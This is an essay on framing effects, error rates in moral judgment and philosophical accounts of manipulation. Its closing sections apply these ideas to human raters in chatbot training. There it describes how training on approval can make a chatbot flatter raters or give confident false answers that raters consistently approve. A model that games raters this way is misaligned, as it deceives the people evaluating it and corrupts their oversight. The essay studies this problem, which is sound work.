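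McDonald, Graves and colleagues (2021), in *Valence framing effects on moral judgments*, object that a gap between two groups' answers does not measure the chance that a given person's answer depends on the frame. As with the disease problem, the gap gives only the minimum share of people who would switch. Finding the true rate requires showing both versions to the same people. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021) did this for four types of moral framing effect in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, and concluded that their results strengthen the case that some moral judgments are unreliable.

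McDonald and colleagues also meta-analyzed 146 experiments with 49,564 participants. When different people saw the two versions, the average effect size (d) was 0.50. The published results clustered suspiciously close to the threshold for statistical significance, and correcting for missing studies reduced the estimate to 0.22. The paper presents the meta-analysis as evidence that moral intuitions are less reliable than Demaree-Cotton suggests, but the averages don't obviously support that. On a question that divides people evenly, a d of 0.50 is a gap of a little over 20 percentage points, about the same as Demaree-Cotton's average, and the corrected d of 0.22 is a gap of about 10.

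The two surveys also cover different effects. Most of the experiments in Demaree-Cotton's survey varied the order of the scenarios, while the meta-analysis covers positive and negative wording. Of the meta-analysis's 243 effect sizes, 207 come from the disease problem or modified versions of it. Demaree-Cotton left out the disease problem because participants say which programme they favour, not which is morally right.

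Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) found that even a high level of academic expertise on the issues in question did not appear to reduce the effects of wording or order on philosophers' judgments. This counts against the intuitionist reply that experts do better than the public. Demaree-Cotton gives intuitionists a more promising reply, that researchers have mostly tested strange dilemmas on which people have weak opinions. Order did not significantly affect judgments about pushing a man off a footbridge to stop a trolley, and she expects everyday moral convictions to be similarly stable.

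Outside the laboratory, however, several irrelevant influences may act on one judgment. If three of them each independently determined 20% of answers, together they would determine 49%. Demaree-Cotton noted that nobody had studied how such influences combine.

### How many answers must be wrong

Demaree-Cotton compares the 20% of answers that depend on the frame with Sinnott-Armstrong's 45% chance of error, but the two figures measure different things. If a question has two possible answers and one is correct, a person who switches between them with the frame is right under one of the two frames.

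Suppose that a share s of judges would answer differently under presentations A and B, and that the same answer is correct under both. Write e(A) and e(B) for the share of judges who are wrong under each. Everyone who switches is wrong at least once, so

e(A) + e(B) ≥ s,

and the average error across the two presentations is at least s/2. If 20% of judges switch, the average error is at least 10%.

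With only two possible answers, the average error is exactly s/2 + w, where s is the share of judges who switch and w is the share who are wrong both times. A framing experiment doesn't reveal w. If 20% switch, w could be anything from zero to 80%, and the average error anything from 10% to 90%. Demaree-Cotton's 80% therefore measures stability, which is necessary for reliability but not enough, since a society that approved of slavery however anyone described it would score 100%.

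The bound also gives Sinnott-Armstrong little support. It can't exceed 50%, even if everyone switches, and a single framing effect would have to change the verdicts of 90% of judges to establish an error rate of 45%. He could reply that other irrelevant influences add to the total. McDonald and colleagues argue that a lower error rate may be too high when mistakes do serious harm, as when moral disagreements turn friends into enemies.

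The average of the two error rates describes what happens when both presentations are equally common. Someone who controls the presentation can make the error rate lower or higher. If he shows each judge the version that leads her to the correct answer, none of the judges who would switch makes an error. If he shows each judge the other version, all of them do, and the minimum error rate rises from s/2 to s. The switching rate measures how many verdicts he could change, but not whether he would make them more accurate.

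The bound doesn't apply when no answer is independently correct, as when the options tie or a person's preferences don't rank them. In these cases, s is the share of judges whose verdicts depend on the wording, not the share who err. Whoever chooses the wording determines those verdicts, so they are poor evidence of a settled preference. A judge who answers the two versions differently but thinks they deserve the same answer has also failed by her own standard, even if either answer would have been acceptable alone.

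### What counts as manipulation

Exploitation doesn't require error, since a surgeon can steer a patient towards the operation that is best for her. Philosophers' definitions of manipulation may help identify what it does require. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sorts most of them into three groups, which define manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure.

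If bypassing reason means acting on someone without engaging her reasoning at all, as people imagine hypnosis does, hardly any everyday tactic qualifies. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum defend a more plausible version, which defines manipulation as hidden influence. They count an influence as hidden if the person isn't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it. Framing effects fit the definition well, because people seldom notice how wording affects them.

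Klenk argues in *(Online) Manipulation* that manipulation can also happen in full view. In one of his examples, a father repeatedly tells his daughter that he and her mother will be sick with fear if she visits New York. She feels so guilty that she cancels the trip, although he does this openly. Hidden influence isn't always manipulation either. A patient may not notice what a nurse does during an operation, but the nurse isn't manipulating him.

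According to the philosopher Robert Noggle's trickery account, a manipulator tries to make someone believe, want or feel something in a way that he himself regards as faulty. A surgeon manipulates his patient on this account if he thinks that patients should treat 90% survival and 10% mortality alike, but counts on her not doing so. He doesn't manipulate her if he believes that the survival figure gives her a more accurate picture. *Interpersonal Manipulation* calls this the most influential account, but argues that it fails.

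Klenk instead proposes that manipulation is careless influence. In *Rethinking Manipulation*, a later blog post, he explains that the word "careless" misled people, because many manipulators plan with great care. He now calls his account the indifference view. On this view, whether influence is manipulative depends on whether the aim of revealing reasons explains why the influencer chose that method. People who share fake news, for example, often do so to show which group they belong to, so the aim of revealing reasons doesn't explain what they share.

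These accounts differ on the father and the surgeon, but they all depend on how an influence works or why someone used it, and a pair of conflicting answers doesn't show either one.

### Four possible conditions

A defender of the patient's inference could add conditions to it:

- the judge accepts that the two presentations are equivalent
- the shift is larger than the ordinary variation in her answers to a repeated question
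- someone or something selected the presentation for its effect on her
- she disowns her verdict after seeing both versions

The acceptance condition is meant to exclude cases where the judge sees a relevant difference between the presentations. It lets her decide whether they are equivalent, as Tversky and Kahneman's reflection test does. But a judge can accept an equivalence too quickly if she overlooks what she would normally infer from a speaker's choice of words.

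To apply the condition about repeat variation, researchers need to know how often people change their answers when nothing relevant has changed. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, gave 288 people six dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save others, then repeated them six to eight days later with only the characters' names changed. On a seven-point scale, 14% of the ratings crossed the midpoint, from "should do it" to "should not" or the reverse, with a range of 8% to 20% across the dilemmas. Only about a fifth of these reversals came from people who reported changing their minds after thinking about a dilemma or discussing it, so good reasons don't seem to explain most of them.

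If 20% of people crossed the midpoint after a change of wording, much of the switching could therefore be ordinary wavering. However, subtracting 14 points from a 20-point gap between two groups would be wrong, because switches in opposite directions have already cancelled out in that gap. The right comparison is between people who answer the same wording twice and people who answer two different wordings. Even that comparison shows only how wording affects a group, not why a particular patient changed her mind.

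The selection condition is the only one about the presenter. A useful test is whether he would still have used the wording if it had pushed people the other way. A surgeon who quotes survival rates to get a signature would then have switched to mortality rates, while one who quotes them out of habit, or because they are in his hospital's leaflet, would have kept using them.

The last condition is that the judge disowns her verdict. If exploitation required this, few framing effects would qualify, since most people in the beef experiment by McKenzie and colleagues stood by their conflicting ratings. But a person can stand by her answer and still have been exploited, just as victims of fraud sometimes defend the person who cheated them. She may also disown an answer for which nobody else is to blame, such as one she gave when tired.

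### A surgeon, a speaker, a trader and a liar

The table applies the conditions to four cases.

| | Accepts the equivalence | Shift exceeds repeat variation | Selected for its effect | Disowns the verdict | Exploited? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon quotes only the survival rate | Usually | Yes, for patients as a group | Depends on his reason | Varies | Depends on his reason |
| Speaker's wording conveys real information | No | Yes | No | No | No |
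| Trader uses a price reversal | In part | Yes | Yes | In part | Yes |
| Seller tells a lie that works in any wording | Yes | No shift | Yes | Only once she learns the truth | Yes |

The surgeon's familiar defence is that he has to describe the risk somehow, and even if he gives both rates, one must come first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers with the example of Jones, who is travelling to a job interview on a crowded subway train. He can't avoid bumping into other passengers, and he uses this as cover to bump a rival candidate out of the door just as it closes. Jones isn't excused by the fact that some bumping was inevitable, and a surgeon who picks a description because it will get him the answer he wants isn't excused by the fact that every description influences patients.

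A surgeon who picks his words to secure consent tries to exploit all his patients, but he succeeds only with those whose answers depend on the wording. Many patients would choose the same treatment under either wording, so his motive doesn't settle whether he exploited a particular patient. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum similarly count hidden influence as manipulation only if it succeeds.

A speaker's wording can change a listener's verdict, and the speaker may want it to. A doctor who has doubts about a treatment might mention its failures to make her patient hesitate. The doctor's doubts bear on the merits of the treatment, so the patient's verdict is not exploited.

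Now suppose that the doctor has no doubts, but knows that mentioning failures will suggest that she does. What she says is true, and the patient reasons well from her choice of words to a false conclusion about what she thinks. He would deny that the two descriptions are equivalent when a doctor gives them, so he doesn't meet the acceptance condition, but the doctor has still exploited his verdict. Requiring judges to accept the equivalence would excuse anyone who misleads people through implication.

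The trader's case is Lichtenstein's interview with the student who lost 149 points. His answers were too steady for wavering to explain the reversal, and Lichtenstein designed the trades around them. If the points had been real money and Lichtenstein a real trader, she would have exploited him, even though he accepted her criticism only in part and kept all his answers. She acted openly and reminded him of his answers, so the case fits the hidden-influence account poorly.

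In the last case, Nick is selling a 1984 car that has done 40,000 miles. A third of the cars of that model and year break down at about 50,000 miles. When the buyer, Kathy, asks which year had the fault, he falsely tells her it was 1983, and she pays $4,700. Suppose she would have believed him however he had worded it. Her verdict is then invariant, and it is also sensible given what he told her. An observer who looked for exploitation by rewording Nick's claim would find nothing wrong.

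A failure of invariance is neither necessary for exploitation, as the false claim shows, nor sufficient, as the surgeon who speaks from habit shows. In each of the exploited verdicts, the presenter chose what to present for its effect, without regard to the merits, and that choice made a difference to the answer. Changing the wording is one way to test whether the choice made a difference, but finding out why the presenter made it takes other evidence, such as the presenter's instructions, incentives, or behavior when a different wording would work better for them.

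### People who rate AI outputs

Companies that build AI chatbots rely heavily on human verdicts. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare or rate a chatbot's responses, and developers train a separate model, called a reward model, to predict those judgments. They then train the chatbot to produce responses that the reward model scores highly.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many of these judgments may not express genuine preferences. Some raters have no opinion and answer because the task requires it, some construct a preference on the spot, and some misread the task. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that raters often have stable preferences when one response is clearly better. They are concerned about ratings of qualities like harmfulness or political neutrality, where people may have to work out a view as they go.

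The researchers looked for inconsistent ratings in two public datasets. In PRISM, one person rated the same exchange, "Hello" followed by an offer of help, at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. The researchers classified 25 of 44 such conflicts as cases where the rater had no real preference and 14 as constructed preferences. These proportions don't show how common such ratings are, because the researchers picked the 44 cases for having scores at least 15 points apart.

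The other dataset, PluriHarms, contains ratings of how harmful various requests to a chatbot are. The researchers identified three pairs of requests they considered equivalent. When the same person rated both requests in a pair, the scores differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases and by 16 to 30 points in another 12.5%. In the most extreme case, a rater gave 100 to one request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to another.

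These results don't yet meet the first two conditions. The researchers decided which requests were equivalent, and the raters may have disagreed. One of the reactor requests mentioned ignoring alarms, while the other referred to maximising power output, which a hurried reader could take for an engineering question. No one in PluriHarms rated an identical request twice, so we can't measure ordinary variation and subtract it. The nearest comparison comes from PRISM, where scores for identical or nearly identical items differed by at least 15 points in 19.9% of cases. The figure for equivalent requests in PluriHarms is higher, at 29.2%, but the two datasets had different raters, who were asked about different things.

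Ghafouri and colleagues also found that the less consistent raters in PluriHarms gave harm ratings about 13 points lower on average. Part of this difference may arise because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Leaving out the less consistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the requests. This shows that the choice of raters matters a great deal, but not that the remaining raters were right.

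*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) provides a better measure of repeat variation. Participants chose which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, and six of the comparisons appeared twice in every session. Among the 404 people who completed at least three sessions, answers departed from a person's usual choice between 6% and 20% of the time on average, depending on the comparison. Answers were less stable for harder comparisons. These rates understate how often two of a person's answers conflict. Someone who independently departs from her usual choice 20% of the time will give different answers on two occasions 32% of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2).

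The researchers shuffled the order of the patients and their characteristics each time, so some of the variation in people's answers could be due to presentation. They say that when a person gives several answers, the one an AI system should follow depends on why the person's answer changed, because a considered change of values deserves weight and a lapse of attention doesn't. The choices alone aren't enough to tell which of these happened.

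### Ratings against rankings

Procedure invariance also matters here because some developers ask raters to score single responses and others ask them to choose between two. If raters behaved like the gamblers in the preference reversal experiments, they might choose one response and score the other higher. Landy and colleagues found such reversals in moral judgments, which gives some reason to expect them in judgments of harm.

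Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, compared two ways of learning how strongly people prefer one response to another. In one, five raters stated what they would pay to replace a response with a better one, for more than 25,000 pairs of responses. The other, which is the usual method, infers strength of preference from choices, assuming that people choose the better response more often when the improvement is larger. But nearly everyone would choose a response without a spelling mistake over the same response with one, and sound medical advice over dangerous advice, so their choices don't show that the second improvement matters far more.

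Whitfill and Slocum trained one model on the payments and another on the choices, then tested how well each predicted payments it had not seen. The model trained on payments had a squared error 56% smaller than the other model's. We would expect it to have some advantage, since it was trained on the same kind of answer it had to predict. The result still suggests that choices are a poor guide to how much people say an improvement is worth.

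This disagreement is about strength of preference, however, and is not a preference reversal. The raters named one sum for the difference between two responses instead of pricing each separately, so the payment could hardly favour one response while the choice favoured the other. A direct test would have the same people choose between two responses and, on another occasion, score each one alone. Researchers could then compare how often the rejected response got the higher score with how often people change their choice when they face the same pair again.

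### Selection without intention

Nothing in these datasets suggests that anyone exploited the raters. People who score "Hello" at 10 and then at 100 are inconsistent, but nobody worded the exchange to move their scores. Training a chatbot on their approval can change this, because training selects wording that gets more approval.

Suppose two responses contain the same advice, but one begins by praising the user's question, and raters score that one five points higher. The reward model learns to give praise a higher score, and training then makes praise more common. Praise spreads because of its effect on raters, although no engineer decided to flatter them and the chatbot need not have any intentions. Whitfill and Slocum cite several studies in which measures based on human preferences rewarded length, polish or flattery, sometimes even when factual errors were left uncorrected.

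Philosophers disagree about whether this could be manipulation. In *(Online) Manipulation*, Klenk doubts that hidden influence counts as manipulation when nobody intends it. But in *Manipulation, injustice, and technology*, Klenk (2022) argues that technology can manipulate people even if it has no intentions, because an injustice explains manipulated behaviour, and an injustice need not be intentional. A Cardiff University blog post, *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention*, similarly groups people, recommender systems and generative AI together as sources of influence that is not accidental, whether or not anyone intends it. What a system optimises for can explain its influence much as a purpose explains a person's.

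The selection condition requires only that something selected the presentation for its effect, so a rater's verdict can be exploited even if there is nobody to accuse. Developers who know that their raters reward empty praise, and keep training on the same scores, are harder to excuse, because they have become indifferent to whether the approval reflects reasons. Klenk's later account treats that indifference as the mark of manipulation.

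But training on raters' approval also makes good features more common. Raters like clear explanations as well as praise, and clarity does bear on the merits. To distinguish good features from those that exploit raters, researchers could hold the content of a response fixed and compare the wording a model used before training with the wording it used afterwards. If raters agree that the content is the same, but score the later wording higher by more than their scores ordinarily vary, training has probably produced wording that sways them for reasons unrelated to the content. Even then, the researchers would have to check that the new wording isn't simply easier to understand.

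This test would miss a chatbot that learned to behave like Nick. If raters approve a confident false answer in every wording, they will be consistent, and only someone who checks the facts will discover the problem.

Where wording does matter, selecting wordings for approval makes its effects worse. Imagine that 20% of raters would approve of a bad response in one wording and reject it in another. If the wording varied at random, about half of these raters would approve of it, so wording would make 10% of all ratings wrong. A chatbot trained on approval will tend to settle on the wording they approve of, which raises the figure towards 20%. Collecting more ratings doesn't lower it, because every new rater sees the same wording.
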